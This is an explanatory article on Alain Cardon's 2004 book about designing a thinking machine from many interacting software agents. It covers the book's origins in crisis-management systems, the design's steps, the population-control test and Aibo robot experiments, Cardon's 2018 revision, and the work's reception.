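# Alain Cardon's "Modéliser et concevoir une machine pensante" (2004) and its design of a thinking machine

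## The book and the earlier work it grew from

*Modéliser et concevoir une machine pensante* ("Modelling and designing a thinking machine") is a book by the French computer scientist Alain Cardon, published by Vuibert in 2004. It is about artificial consciousness, Cardon's name for a computed system that generates representations of its situation and of itself. In his design, a very large number of small programs run side by side and exchange messages. Other programs describe this activity as shapes and use those descriptions to steer it. Cardon intends the system to produce its own representations, intentions and emotions.

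Cardon was born in 1946, according to the French national library's record of *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In the late 1990s Cardon worked at INSA Rouen, an engineering school, and at LIP6, the computer science laboratory of the University of Paris 6. The publisher's page for *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* describes Cardon as a professor of computer science who had retired from LIP6 and led research at LITIS, a computing laboratory in Rouen. Most of Cardon's published work is less exotic than the book. The bibliographic database entry *Alain Cardon* lists 29 papers from 1997 to 2018 (one of them, on aortic surgery, is probably a namesake's), on subjects such as workshop scheduling, electronic commerce, transport on demand and the maintenance of wind farms. Three of the titles mention consciousness or emotion. Cardon uses much the same method throughout, dividing a problem among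 many small interacting programs. Cardon (2022), a book published in April of that year, applies the method even to the formation of molecules.

A first version of the book came out in March 2003 with Éditions Automates Intelligents, the publishing arm of a French website on robotics and artificial intelligence, under the subtitle *Approche constructible de la conscience artificielle* ("a constructible approach to artificial consciousness"). Vuibert published its edition the following year. The June 2003 bulletin of the French Association for Artificial Intelligence, AFIA (2003), lists Cardon on the association's committee, alongside Jean-Paul Baquiast and Christophe Jacquemin, the two editors of Automates Intelligents. In the same issue, AFIA's president, Marc Schoenauer, observed that many people, including industrialists, had grown tired of waiting for artificial intelligence and were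 looking instead to complex systems, swarm intelligence and artificial life. Schoenauer asked the members where the border lay between artificial intelligence and these other fields, and Cardon's project falls roughly on that border.

The word "constructible" in the subtitle reflects Cardon's question, which was mainly how to build a thing that thinks and only secondarily how to define thinking. He put this most plainly much later, in *Au-delà de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), where he set out to show how the human mind is organized, how a person generates thoughts and comes to feel them, and what kinds of computing elements can be used to transpose all this to a machine. The transposition makes sense only if thinking is a process that a computer can carry out. In *Vers une technologie de la conscience* (2012), a working group of the Académie des technologies summed up Cardon's starting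 point as the assertion that every thought is computable. The group wrote this eight years after the Vuibert edition, but its summary fits what Cardon had been writing since 1998.

### Agents, emergence and two senses of consciousness

An agent, in this field, is a small program that acts on its own and exchanges messages with other agents. A multi-agent system is a program made of many such agents, and its overall behaviour comes from their interactions. A crowd in a station corridor works in a similar way. People walk in both directions, and each of them watches only the few people just ahead and steps aside when somebody comes the other way. The crowd soon sorts itself into lanes that nobody planned. Computer scientists call such a pattern emergent because it is a property of the whole crowd and not of any single walker. The crowd is also self-organizing if the lanes form again without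 outside direction after a luggage trolley breaks them up.

*Toward Adaptive Information Systems*, a February 1998 paper by Cardon and Lesage, describes emergence as the "acknowledgement at a certain time" that a changing organization has settled into some overall form. Cardon's use of the term depends on the difference between observing an organization from outside and being part of it. People walking in a corridor may not notice that they have formed lanes, while someone on a footbridge above sees the lanes at a glance. In an ordinary simulation, the researcher at the screen recognizes the overall form. Cardon and Lesage give this task to other agents, so that the recognition becomes part of the program and can influence the organization.

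"Consciousness" also has several senses. The Académie's working group borrowed a division into four from the philosopher Ned Block. Access consciousness means that a content is available for reasoning and for the control of action. Self-consciousness is a representation of oneself that gives mental life some unity. Reflective consciousness is the ability to represent and examine one's own mental operations, as when somebody notices halfway through a sum that the method is wrong. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt quality of experience, such as what it is like to have a toothache or to see red. A program that keeps a record of its own reasoning and uses it to correct itself has at least part of reflective consciousness. This doesn't establish whether the program has phenomenal consciousness, and better record-keeping would not obviously settle the question.

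The working group considered only the reflective sense, asking which of the functions that people ascribe to their consciousness a machine could perform. Cardon has been less cautious, at least in later years. The part of *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2018) on the computer system has sections on "the sensation of thinking" and "the feeling of existing". This wording may not reflect what he meant in 2004, but it shows that he came to describe the project as aiming at both senses. An argument that supports one sense can easily be mistaken for support for the other.

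### From crisis management to artificial consciousness

The agents in Cardon's design grew out of earlier work on crisis management. After an industrial accident, the police, the fire service, emergency doctors and public officials direct their people from separate headquarters, and each has its own understanding of the situation. *A Model of Crisis Management System including Mental Representations* (Cardon and Durand, 1997) criticises existing information systems for passing on the facts these people reported without the judgements behind them. A misunderstanding between two services could then go unnoticed and grow into a second crisis.

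Their remedy was to let users attach opinions to the messages they sent or read, and to have the program create agents for those opinions, such as doubt, trust or incomprehension. Cardon and Durand called them parasitic agents because they attach to the agent that represents a user and spread from there to its neighbours. An agent for doubt gains weight when somebody doubts strongly, and copies itself when many people doubt or one person doubts many things. It can also take over functions from other agents or merge with them. Another set of agents grouped the users whose judgements matched and showed the result to the operators as a three-dimensional picture.

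The system rests on a hypothesis that matters for all of Cardon's later work, namely that the structure formed by the agents expresses the meaning of what the users are telling one another. Cardon and Durand present this as an assumption and do not compare the picture on the screen with what the users had in mind. That gap may not matter much for a control room display, since operators can judge for themselves whether the display helps, but it matters much more when the same idea is the basis for a theory of thought.

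That step came quickly. In February 1998 LIP6 issued a 91-page research report, Cardon's *Les systèmes adaptatifs à architecture d'agents dynamiques* (1998), with the subtitle "an approach to artificial consciousness". By its abstract, the report proceeds in three steps:

1. It picks out typical features of consciousness, which Cardon regards as an organization able to generate forms of thought by emergence. The architecture of the brain and the central nervous system serves as the reference.
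2. It models some of these features at the symbolic level, that is, in terms of signs and their meanings, with no attempt to copy neurons. The result is an adaptive system that organizes itself.
3. It presents a system of hybrid, dynamic agents whose structure reshapes itself as they run. ("Hybrid" usually means a mixture of cognitive agents, which hold knowledge and pursue goals, and reactive agents, which simply respond to what reaches them.)

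The abstract calls this last system "effectivement implémentable" (actually implementable), which is a claim about feasibility rather than a report of a running program.

The paper with Franck Lesage, dated the same month, describes such a system in working detail. It still deals with emergency communications, but its vocabulary has shifted from the users' opinions to the "concern" and "intentionality" of the system itself. Cardon and Lesage reason that a program with one fixed task behaves like an automaton, however strongly its designer builds in the drive to finish. A program that has to set its own tasks must first register that some feature of its surroundings matters, and place itself in relation to that feature, before there is any problem to solve. They then say that no single agent, however well built, can supply this concern, and that it has to result from the self-organization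 of a great many agents. Much of Cardon's later work depends on this second claim. The paper states it as a conviction without deriving it, and a sceptic could accept the need for concern and still ask why a crowd of agents should provide it.

The system has four groups of agents. A user sends a text together with a judgement about its subject and a mark for how strongly the judgement holds. These markings activate *aspectual agents*, each representing one category of meaning. An aspectual agent passes through up to four states. In the first, it checks whether the incoming messages are numerous and strong enough for it to proceed. In the second, it queries other agents to find out whether conditions favour it. In the third, it strengthens some agents, deletes weak ones and sends copies of itself into the systems of neighbouring users. If it reaches the fourth, its category counts as a lasting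 point of view of that user. A list of numbers describes each agent at every moment, so the program can treat the whole population as a cloud of points with distances between them, which Cardon and Lesage call the agents' landscape.

*Morphology agents* work on the landscape, where small precursor agents appear, each with a position, a weight and a range. These attract one another until they form larger clusters, which link into star-shaped groups called chreods (a term from developmental biology for a channelled path of growth). In Cardon and Lesage's example, a chreod marks an oddity, a contradiction, an agreement or something the system cannot classify. *Analysis agents* then compare the chreods with emergency plans and records of past events, and describe the situation and how it might develop.

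*Decisional agents* add feedback to what is otherwise a one-way process from message to account. They act on the other three groups, strengthening some developments and suppressing others. One decisional agent may lead the analysis to treat the accident as under control because the prefect (the state's local representative) is issuing orders. Another, which works on a different principle, will lead it to search for contradictions between the orders and their execution. The same messages thus yield different readings depending on which agents prevail, and Cardon and Lesage regard this bias as the system's own concern. Artificial consciousness comes up only at this point in the paper, in the limited claim that the system acquires "some characteristics" of it if the behaviour of the decisional agents can mutate.

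Eyrolles published Cardon's book *Conscience artificielle et systèmes adaptatifs* in 1999, though some bibliographies date it 2000. The title names the two themes of the LIP6 report, artificial consciousness and adaptive systems.

### The problems left for the next book

Cardon and Lesage reported that they had studied the morphology agents most closely. They were still programming the analysis agents, of which they had only a limited number, and were still building the decisional agents. They called the process the decisional agents were to drive "hard to stabilize". A prototype had come through a first trial on a simulated accident at Le Havre, but the part of the system meant to supply concern was unfinished. The difficulty was in the design as well as the programming. When some agents reshape others, which in turn influence the first, the loop may settle, swing back and forth, or never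 come to rest. If emergence means that the organization has settled, a system that never settles produces no thought.

The crisis system also relied on people to supply meaning. They labelled their own messages with doubt or confidence, and Cardon and Lesage expected the decisional agents to "heavily depend on the decision makers' wishes". A machine that is to have thoughts of its own cannot rely on people for its judgements and needs an internal source of concern. The 1998 model describes the mechanisms for spreading and weighing concerns much more fully than their origin.

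The problem was worse in large systems, because the more agents a system has, the less its designer can predict what it will do. Cardon's idea of thought required a great many agents. In *Massive multi-agent systems control* (2004), Campagne, Cardon and colleagues reviewed the available methods and found none adequate. A designer can tune a couple of agents by hand, but not a large organization. Theories of emergence try to produce the right overall behavior by designing each agent correctly, but many of them assume that agents always cooperate, which natural systems do not support. Genetic methods, which breed agents by selection, do not need that assumption, but nobody can understand how the result works.

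They proposed letting the system represent its state as shapes and use the shapes to control itself. They refer readers to the March 2003 version of *Modéliser et concevoir une machine pensante* for a fuller description, which makes the paper one of the better guides to the book's contents. They also trace the term "aspectual" to the book, although Cardon and Lesage had used it five years earlier.

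In 1998, the distances in the landscape reflected both what the agents stood for and how they were arranged. In the 2004 paper, the shapes describe only the agents' activity and organization, not their meaning, so the same method can serve any multi-agent system. However, a shape alone no longer indicates what the system is doing, and the program has to learn from experience which shapes go with which behaviour.

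## How the machine is meant to produce thoughts, intentions and emotions

The agents in the 2003–04 design belong to three groups, which Campagne and colleagues call organizations. Each agent in the *aspectual organization* represents one feature of the situation, and their joint activity carries the content of a thought. The *morphological organization* turns that activity into shapes. The *analysis organization* learns which shapes go with which behaviour and steers the aspectual agents accordingly. This changes the shape of their activity, and the process repeats.

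The book rests on two main hypotheses, according to the Académie des technologies working group. The first is that thought is computable, which Cardon defends against three objections: religious and spiritual belief, the possibility that thought depends on matter and time being continuous, and the possibility that thinking is too complex for present computers. Answering all three would show that nothing rules the project out, but not that this design succeeds. The second hypothesis is that thought needs a material body in contact with its surroundings. Cardon follows the neurologist António Damasio, who holds that an organism can think only if it constantly feels emotions about the state and posture of its body. Cardon therefore calls for an elaborate robot as well as a massively parallel computer.

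In a fictional example that does not come from Cardon, a hospital delivery robot comes across a silver balloon hanging at knee height in a corridor. The robot has no record of balloons. The object blocks the way like a box but drifts aside when the robot approaches, as a person might.

### From a situation to interacting agents

The builder first breaks situations into features and assigns each feature to a light agent. For emergency messages, Cardon and Lesage could use general categories of meaning that they regarded as invariant. A robot needs features that its sensors can detect, so the hospital robot might have agents for *obstacle*, *living thing* and *light object*, among thousands of others. An aspectual agent promotes its own category, taking account of which other agents are active, and does not have to be right about the situation.

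The alternative would be to write a rule for each kind of object. Cardon (1998), in *Modélisation des Systèmes Adaptatifs par Agents*, argued that a mechanistic approach cannot cope with systems that simulate living organisms or social structures, because these systems adapt and behave irregularly. Someone would also have to anticipate each kind of object, such as a balloon, to write its rule. Feature agents can treat an unknown object as a new combination of features they already recognize.

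This works only if the list includes the right features. Cardon's method is incremental, so a builder can add agents as gaps appear, but neither he nor his co-authors give an algorithm for choosing them. A bad choice would show when the robot behaved the same way towards two things that call for different behaviour. Without an agent for weight, for instance, it might handle the balloon and a steel drum in the same way.

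In the second step the agents interact. The range sensor activates *obstacle*, the drifting movement activates *living thing*, and each agent strengthens some neighbours and weakens others. The builder has to get sensible overall behaviour from these interactions without relying on tuning by hand, purely cooperative agents or breeding, the three methods that Campagne and colleagues reject.

The system is hard to tune by hand, both because of its size and because agents appear, disappear and change their structure while the program runs. These changes also mean that nobody can specify the whole system in advance.

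Supporters of cooperative agents, as in a theory from IRIT, a computing laboratory in Toulouse, argue that settling each local conflict is enough to produce good behaviour overall. The objection that nature does not work this way is fairly weak, since an engineer need not copy nature. A better objection is that, in the balloon example, the robot might lose its only hint that the object can move if *living thing* gave way to *obstacle* as soon as they clashed.

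Bred agents are opaque, and this is a reason not to rely on breeding alone, since the system is supposed to observe and analyse itself. A builder could still breed the agents and then add a layer that describes them, which is roughly what the remaining steps would allow.

The second step also lacks a general algorithm. Cardon expects a useful organization to form, but the agents' activity could instead die away, or the same few agents could win whatever the robot encountered. The builder would notice either fault quickly, because the robot would stop responding to its surroundings or respond to everything in the same way.

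### From activity to numbers and shapes

In the third step, each agent computes its aspectual vector, the list of numbers that describes its activity and its position among the other agents. The vector is *v* = *f*(*s*), where *s* is the agent's state. The mapping *f* uses only part of the state. Campagne and colleagues let the designer choose which quantities it measures, since these depend on how the agent is built.

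Suppose that each of the hospital robot's vectors has two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how many messages an agent sends. The second is the agent's position on a line where agents in frequent contact lie close together. *Obstacle* might then have the vector (0.8, 0.2) and *living thing* (0.8, 0.9). They send an equal number of messages but are hardly in contact with each other. *Light object*, at (0.1, 0.5), sends very few messages.

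The numbers make thousands of dissimilar agents comparable. Campagne and colleagues liken the result to phase space, in which physicists represent each possible state of a system as a point. The comparison is helpful but overstates how well the measures predict behavior. In classical mechanics, the positions and momenta of all the particles in an isolated system determine what it will do next, whereas a few measures of activity may not. If the designer has picked the wrong measures, two populations that are about to behave differently will have the same vectors. A builder could look for such cases in recordings of the robot at work.

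The fourth step is to describe the whole collection of vectors, the landscape, as shapes. Morphological agents look for recurrent features, similarities, oppositions, and dominant or recessive groups. In the balloon example, they find two clusters of about equal strength with little communication between them. They have no access to what the aspectual agents represent, so they might find the same shape if the robot had received two incompatible delivery orders.

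Leaving out the meanings keeps the method general, but it then depends on the hypothesis that the shapes correlate with the system's behaviour. Campagne and colleagues say that they do if the designer computes them in "a proper way", but at the end of the paper they still list the properties of a useful description among the things to be understood. For the general case, they state a requirement but have no algorithm that meets it. The hypothesis also risks circularity, because a builder who found no correlation could always conclude that the shapes had been computed improperly. A fair test would fix the method of computing them beforehand. The hypothesis would fail if the robot behaved in clearly different ways under one shape, or if its behaviour stayed the same while the shapes kept changing.

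### Steering the agents, and the state of thought

The analysis agents come in at the fifth step. As the system runs, they sort the shapes into types and record whether each type went with good or bad behaviour. The designer defines "good" through guidelines, for example that some overall variable should stay near a given value. When the system strays from them, the analysis agents can give the aspectual agents direct orders. They can also pick a better shape from past experience and pass it to the morphological agents as a target.

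Steering by shape requires a mapping in the other direction. Given a target vector *v\**, the agent has to change its state from *s* to some *s′* for which *f*(*s′*) is close to *v\**. Campagne and colleagues call this the "reciprocal" of the first mapping, though it need not be a strict mathematical inverse, since many states can produce the same numbers. If the target for *living thing* is an activity of 0.3 instead of 0.8, the agent can reach this by sending fewer messages about the present object or by requiring stronger evidence before it reacts to anything. The second method also makes a hospital robot slower to recognise patients, so the designer has to decide, for each kind of agent, which settings the reverse mapping may alter.

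Suppose that in the past two equal clusters have accompanied stop-and-start driving, one dominant cluster has accompanied steady driving, and the designer's guideline is to keep the robot moving. The analysis agents will then set one dominant cluster as the target. The robot meets this target equally well by treating the balloon as an obstacle or as a living thing, so steering by shape can end the wavering without making the outcome correct. The correction has to come from the aspectual agents and the sensors. If the robot edges forward and the balloon gives way at a very light touch, *light object* becomes active, draws in its neighbours and forms a cluster that gains strength relative to the other two.

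Campagne and colleagues programmed this fifth step for one small case, a test of population control, which leaves open whether it works for a system with something to think about. Steering also changes the population from which the analysis agents learned, so the correlation they found between shape and behaviour may no longer hold. In that case, the shape would reach its target while the behaviour stayed bad.

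Sixth and last, the builder treats a stabilized organization as a thought. According to the Académie's summary of the book, the aspectual and morphological agents influence each other, and when the whole stabilizes, it is in an "état de pensée", a state of thought. Cardon added in 2018 that the forms are stable only for a very short time, and that a thinking system does not go from an initial to a final state for each thought. The robot's thought of the balloon would be the cluster around *light object*, for as long as that cluster held together and guided the robot past the balloon.

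This step most needs an algorithm, but neither the summary nor the 2004 paper contains one. A builder would have to know how steady the organization must be, and for how long. Stability is also very common. A thermostat settles at its set temperature, and a crashed program is stable too. To count as the thought of a balloon, a stable pattern must at least differ from the pattern for a box, form less readily in an empty corridor than when a balloon is present, and affect what the robot does next. Even a system that met these conditions would not confirm that thought is stabilization, which Cardon adopts as a definition.

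### Representation, intention, emotion and the body

When Cardon applied the design to robots in 2006, he divided the controlling system into two parts. One builds a representation of the robot moving through its environment, using symbols and concepts. The other represents the first part geometrically, as changing shapes. The hospital robot would have a representation of the balloon and a second one of the activity that produced the first. Neither has to resemble a picture. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, Cardon borrows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's idea that a representation is something taken as the thing it refers to. In Cardon's design, that something is a pattern of active agents.

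The geometrical part is the best reason to credit the design with reflective consciousness, but it is a limited one because the shapes leave out meaning. A person can notice halfway through a sum that the method is wrong, whereas a morphological agent could register only that the calculation had become disorganized, which a wrong method need not cause. The analysis agents could learn to connect certain shapes with certain errors, but only errors that had already shown up in behaviour.

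According to the Académie's group, Cardon describes two levels of consciousness. Core consciousness is the perception of oneself apprehending the world, and extended consciousness places the individual in time. The book models emotion and a "proto-self" before thought and the "self", which fits the hypothesis that thinking requires a feeling body.

**Intention.** In 1998 Cardon and Lesage described motivated action as a sequence in which the system worries about a sign in its surroundings, forms a representation of it, makes plans, acts, and evaluates what has changed. They contrasted this with the usual method of giving an agent a fixed list of needs, each with a number that falls to zero when the need is satisfied. The guidelines of the 2004 paper look rather like the usual method, since a designer who tells the system to keep a variable near a certain value has also fixed a need in advance.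 By the 1998 standard, the control loop on its own is still an automaton, though it regulates itself in an unusual way.

The machine's wants must therefore come from something else. Cardon and Itmi (2016), in *New Autonomous Systems*, assume that beliefs, desires and intentions exist only at the level of the whole architecture, as patterns in the coordinated behaviour of its agents. On this view, the hospital robot's intention to get past the balloon is a lasting bias in the whole population of agents towards patterns that get the robot past, and no single agent has that intention. This explains where an intention is located better than why the system has that intention and no other. Cardon and Itmi later addressed this question with separate algorithms for determining a new intent and for activating a "tendency". When the Académie's group combined Cardon's model with two others, it added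 built-in values, such as a need for energy or light, and let changes in these values produce drives.

**Emotion.** In 2005–06, Cardon and his colleagues explained emotion through loops of activation, which they compared to feedback loops in electronics. One group of agents activates another, which activates the first again. Their computable version of emotion is the system's management of these loops according to their shape. If the balloon swings suddenly towards the robot, *living thing* activates *collision*. The robot then brakes and looks again, which activates *living thing* more strongly. Within moments the loop includes most of the agents, and the system is no longer attending to the delivery. The analysis agents recognise the shape of a runaway loop and damp it.

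A runaway loop resembles fright, which also takes over a whole animal at once and then subsides. But a public-address system that howls has a runaway loop too, and a device that detects the howl and turns it down is not regulating an emotion. The difference, if there is one, must lie in what the loop does for the system that contains it. A builder could check whether the "fright" shape appears mainly when something threatens the robot and whether it improves the response. If the shape appeared just as often in harmless situations, the name would add nothing. A loop that passed the check would have the function of fear, but that would not help settle whether the robot is phenomenally conscious.

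The robot's sense of its own body comes from the same operation as everything else. Its motors, joints and sensors activate agents, and Cardon treats the shape of that activity as the body as it exists for the robot. If the balloon's string winds round the left wheel, the motor draws more current, the agents for that side become more active and the shape grows lopsided. This can happen before any agent stands for *string*. The body is therefore a plausible source of the concern that the guidelines fail to provide, because damage or a low battery disturbs the whole organization even if nobody has labelled it important.

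It is less clear that the body has to be material. The agents receive only signals, and a good enough simulation of the wheel, the string and the motor would send them the same ones. Cardon could answer that no simulation matches the variety of a real corridor. That may well be true, but it is a practical reason to build a robot, whereas the hypothesis says that thought *requires* a physical body. Nothing in the three organizations seems to depend on that requirement.

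### What changed after 1998 and what stayed

Much of the design predates the book. The 1998 models already had aspectual agents, a landscape of numbers, agents that found shapes in that landscape, and feedback from later groups of agents to earlier ones. Cardon still held that thought and concern have to emerge from the self-organization of a great many agents. The main changes are in how the system uses the shapes and where its judgements come from.

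| | Model of 1998 | Design of 2003–06 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Messages that people have marked with their judgements | Any activity that agents can stand for; in a robot, its surroundings and its body |
| Shapes | Reflect what the agents mean as well as how they are arranged | Reflect only activity and organization |
| Reading the shapes | Analysis agents compare them with emergency plans and past events | Analysis agents learn which shapes go with which behaviour |
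| Feedback | A fourth group, the decisional agents, strengthens or suppresses developments | Analysis agents give orders or set a target shape, which a reverse mapping turns into changes in the agents |
| Source of concern | Largely the wishes of the decision makers | The designer's guidelines; in a robot, also emotion and the body |

The reverse mapping is probably the most useful addition for a builder. The 1998 feedback was unfinished and hard to stabilize, whereas a target vector gives each agent a definite change to make, and an engineer can measure whether the agent has made it. But the robot then has to learn what its shapes mean, with no emergency staff to point out its mistakes.

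## What was built and tested, and how Cardon revised the design

The best-documented trial of the design tested the use of shapes to steer agents and did not involve thinking. Campagne worked on it with Cardon and with Etienne Collomb and Toyoaki Nishida of the University of Tokyo. They used the three organizations from the 2003 edition of the book to keep a population of agents at about fifty. Later experiments used robots with goals and simple emotions, which is closer to the book's subject, but their results are much harder to assess.

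### The population test

The agents share an environment in which they can see one another and from which they draw energy. An agent can ask another for some of its energy. If the other refuses, the two fight and both lose energy, though the attacker loses less. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero and clones itself if it collects enough. Each agent has a variable called "eagerness", which influences whether it attacks. Fights drain energy from the whole population, so eagerness is a plausible variable for a controller to adjust.

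Campagne and colleagues reduced the aspectual vector to a single number, the agent's "supremacy", which they set equal to its energy. The shape is a histogram showing how many agents have each level of energy. They normalized it to show shares of the population instead of counts, and centred it on the mean, so each agent's energy appears as a distance from the average.

The histogram leaves out the size of the population and its average energy. For example, four agents with energies of 2, 4, 4 and 6 have the same histogram as eight agents with energies of 12, 12, 14, 14, 14, 14, 16 and 16. In both groups, a quarter of the agents are two units below the average, half are at the average and a quarter are two units above it. Yet the first group is close to dying out and the second is not. If the histogram correlates with what the population does next, the reason must therefore be how energy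 is spread among the agents. A population with a few high-energy agents and many low-energy ones may well develop differently from one in which all agents have equal energy.

One analysis agent runs the control. It reads the number of agents directly and classifies the current histogram as good if the population is within the designer's limits of 40 and 60, and as bad otherwise. It intervenes only when the population leaves these limits. It then has the morphological agent compute a correction from the difference between the good and the bad histograms. The aspectual agents receive a recommendation to change their supremacy and try to follow it by changing their eagerness. This process is the simplest form of the general design's reverse mapping.

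The error is the number by which the population falls outside its limits of 40 and 60, added up over all the cycles in a run. For example, populations of 52, 67 and 35 in three successive cycles add 0, 7 and 5, for a total of 12. Each run lasted 1,000 cycles, and each analysis agent's error was averaged over ten runs. The error can be larger for an oversized population than for an extinct one. Extinction adds 40 per cycle, the most that a population below the lower limit can add, whereas a population of 110 adds 50.

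Campagne and colleagues ran 500 tests without control and only 200 with it, because the controlled tests took longer to compute. Control improved the system's behaviour in 85% of cases and made it worse in the other 15%. They suggest that the failures may occur because the analysis agent starts with no knowledge. In some starting configurations it may never come across adequate shapes, and then it learns the wrong ones and steers badly. This is plausible, and one could check it by giving the agent good histograms in advance. The information missing from the histogram could also explain some of the failures.

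In some cases the population stayed at an appropriate level even though fewer than half of the agents complied with the recommendations. This is encouraging for a design with thousands of agents, where a controller can't guarantee that all of them will comply.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the shapes. The controlled runs were compared only with runs that had no control at all, and the analysis agent always had access to the population size. A much simpler program could have used that number alone, making every agent more likely to fight when the population was above 60 and less likely when it was below 40. Campagne and colleagues report no comparison with such a rule. They also report no test in which the controller intervened at the same moments but used scrambled histograms, which would have separated the effect of the shapes from the effect of the timing. The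 result does show that feedback computed from shapes can regulate a population of agents that are free to refuse one another, which is respectable for a first trial.

The system provides very little evidence about thought. Its aspectual agents do not represent features of any situation, so their activity could not give a thought any content. The system also has no body or emotions, and its only goal is a number the designer chose.

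For the next stage, Campagne and colleagues proposed better learning and a richer aspectual vector. They also wanted to follow the shapes through time, which would help with the two groups above because a changing histogram shows more than a single snapshot. Campagne's doctoral thesis, *Systèmes multiagents et morphologie*, followed at the University of Paris 6 in September 2005. Other researchers have cited it when discussing how to relate the settings of individual agents to the behaviour of the whole. They distinguish between understanding that relation, controlling the behaviour and finding the best settings. The population test is about control rather than finding the best settings, since 41 agents are as good a result as 50.

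### Emotions and robots

Mickaël Camus, a researcher at the French computing school Epitech, published the first step towards emotion with Cardon in *Towards an emotional decision-making* (2005). They wanted to build an adaptive system that mirrors human emotional behaviour, and cited psychological research that links emotions to human decisions. They argue that emotion allows a quick decision in a hostile environment, and they wanted a machine with a "restricted emotion" to control a large number of entities. They describe a model, drawing on the 2004 Vuibert edition, in which agents exchange messages without waiting for one another, and the program observes the shape of their activity to generate the emotion and then a plan of action. The shape was used to correct the agents in the population test, but here it must also produce the state from which the machine decides what to do.

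A series of experiments with Aibo, Sony's robot dog, followed in 2006 and 2007. Camus and Cardon appear to have run them, since the two people the robot could recognise were called Alain and Mickaël. The program had more than a thousand agents and ran on a laptop instead of on the robot, for performance reasons. Its agents represented the entries in a structured vocabulary of objects, people, colours, verbs and emotions, and the links between entries served as the robot's experience. Pleasure, for example, was linked to *ball*, *cushion*, *pink* and *Alain*, and dissatisfaction to *work*, *fatigue* and *Alain*.

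In the first experiment, in February 2006, the robot had a ball and a bone in view. The agents for both became active, and so did *sympathy*, because the robot had earlier felt sympathy, as the experimenters put it, for a person associated with a ball or a bone. The active group then narrowed to the bone and later added *in front of*. The experimenters called the group a thought and observed that both the idea and the robot's movements became more precise. *Sympathy* is the most interesting element because no object in the scene supplied it directly. But the experimenters had named the agents and could edit the links by hand while the program ran, so the robot depended on people for the meaning of its activity, much as the 1998 crisis system had depended on its users.

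The second experiment, in July, was about emotion. In a recording without emotions, the robot set out to play ball with Alain and succeeded. In another, with sorrow, joy and love, it became dissatisfied and lost sight of its goal. The experimenters regarded this as a success because they had meant to show emotion disrupting a mental state, but it fits poorly with the argument that emotion helps a machine decide quickly. The experiment also did not test Cardon's theory of emotion as loops of activation, because its emotions were agents in the vocabulary, linked to particular stimuli. The experimenters left a further version for later, in which an emotion would be a periodic movement of whole groups of agents and the frequency of the movement would be its intensity.

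Three more experiments varied the same system:

- In October 2006 the experimenters connected two robots by wireless link and tried to merge their agent organizations. They distinguished three outcomes: one robot leads the other, the two form a new common organization, or they have too little in common to merge.
- In November 2007 they added part of the web language HTML to the vocabulary, and the program generated a simple web page.
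- In December 2007 they altered the settings of the word *work* while a robot was intending to play. It suddenly wanted to work instead.

The last result shows that the vocabulary affected the robot's choices. It also shows how easily someone outside could replace a goal, which makes it harder to regard the goal as the robot's own. The web page supports the claim that the method is general, as does the title of Camus's 2007 thesis, *Système auto-adaptatif générique pour le contrôle de robots ou d'entités logicielles* ("A generic self-adaptive system for controlling robots or software entities").

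These experiments were much closer to a thinking robot than the population test was, because they included sensors, a body and agents that represented things. But the evidence is weaker, consisting mainly of videos and screenshots, with no count of runs or measure of success. The experimenters kept detailed results private. One recording with emotions and one without cannot show that the emotions caused the difference. A fair comparison would have repeated both conditions many times and recorded how often the robot reached the ball.

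None of these programs is the complete machine. Campagne and colleagues mention computing time only to explain why they ran fewer tests with control, not as an obstacle to building the complete machine. In the introduction to *Au-delà de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), Cardon says that anyone developing such systems must address how people will use them, or else justify not building them. He presents this as an open ethical question and does not say there that it held back his own work.

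### The architecture of 2018

By 2018 Cardon had revised the design, dividing the artificial psyche into a non-conscious, a preconscious and a conscious part, and adding an organizational layer that unites the three through information and energy. The division comes from Freud, for whom the preconscious contains what a person is not thinking of but could call to mind. (The English edition calls the first part "unconscious", which is closer to Freud's term than Cardon's own *non-conscient*.) Cardon's account of the human mind, on which he bases the machine, takes up more than half of the book.

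Cardon describes the human system with two models. In the first, the content of a thought lies in groups of neurons, and each group carries one characteristic of the thought. These groups do roughly what the aspectual agents did in the earlier design. Separate control elements, called regulators, act on the groups and help organize them into a thought. Regulators and groups interact through "coactivity", Cardon's term for an exchange that changes the sender as well as the receiver. A regulator is therefore part of the process it regulates, and the groups can alter it in turn.

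The second model merges the regulators with the groups of neurons into what Cardon calls generating forms, so the same components carry meaning and exercise control. This departs greatly from the 2003–04 design, which kept meaning out of the shapes. Components with both a shape and a meaning should be able to distinguish the hospital robot's conflict over the balloon from a conflict between two delivery orders, which the morphological agents could not always do.

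Control that depends on what the components mean is less general, because a builder cannot simply carry it over from one system to another. The population test also becomes somewhat less relevant, because its histograms contained no meaning. The best numerical evidence for Cardon's approach therefore concerns a form of control that the 2018 model no longer uses on its own.

For the computer version, Cardon assigns self-control to regulation agents. Some regulate memory and others regulate tendencies, the system's leanings towards one kind of activity or another. The design also regulates the sensation of thinking. In the human model, Cardon also includes a fundamental impulse and a "regulator of the will". Such elements could give the system an internal source of direction, which the designer's guidelines could not. But a builder still has to choose the first tendencies and their strength,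 so the system's direction still depends on the designer's choices, made at an earlier stage.

Cardon also revised the role of memory. In the population test, the analysis agent used histograms from the past to steer agents in the present. In the 2018 account, the system remembers forms in order to think with them. Cardon contrasts this with looking up a fixed entry in a dictionary. The system has no permanent entries and must reconstruct each idea from forms it produced before, usually with some differences. A hospital robot that had encountered one silver balloon would therefore readily recognise a red one, but errors can also build up because each reconstruction becomes material for later ones.

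Each representation is also supposed to turn into the next, in a flow that Cardon says is impossible to interrupt. The regulators therefore have to hold a form together long enough for the system to use it, and then let it go. Under the 2004 error measure, a population scored well for staying between two limits indefinitely, so a system stuck on a single thought would score perfectly. A test of the newer architecture would need to measure whether the thoughts follow one another in a way that suits the situation, for instance whether the robot stops attending to the balloon once it has passed it and goes back to its delivery.

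## How French readers and researchers judged the design

The book's first supporters were also its first publishers, Jean-Paul Baquiast and Christophe Jacquemin of Automates Intelligents, which also published Cardon's *Un modèle constructible de Système Psychique* ("A constructible model of a psychic system") in 2011. Baquiast's blog post *Mondes Mosaïques* (2015) still listed him as co-editor of the Automates Intelligents site. Cardon therefore had loyal backers for more than a decade, but as publishers they were not independent judges of his work. Independent reviews of the Vuibert edition are hard to find, and most of the evidence about the book's reception comes from researchers who used Cardon's ideas in their own work.

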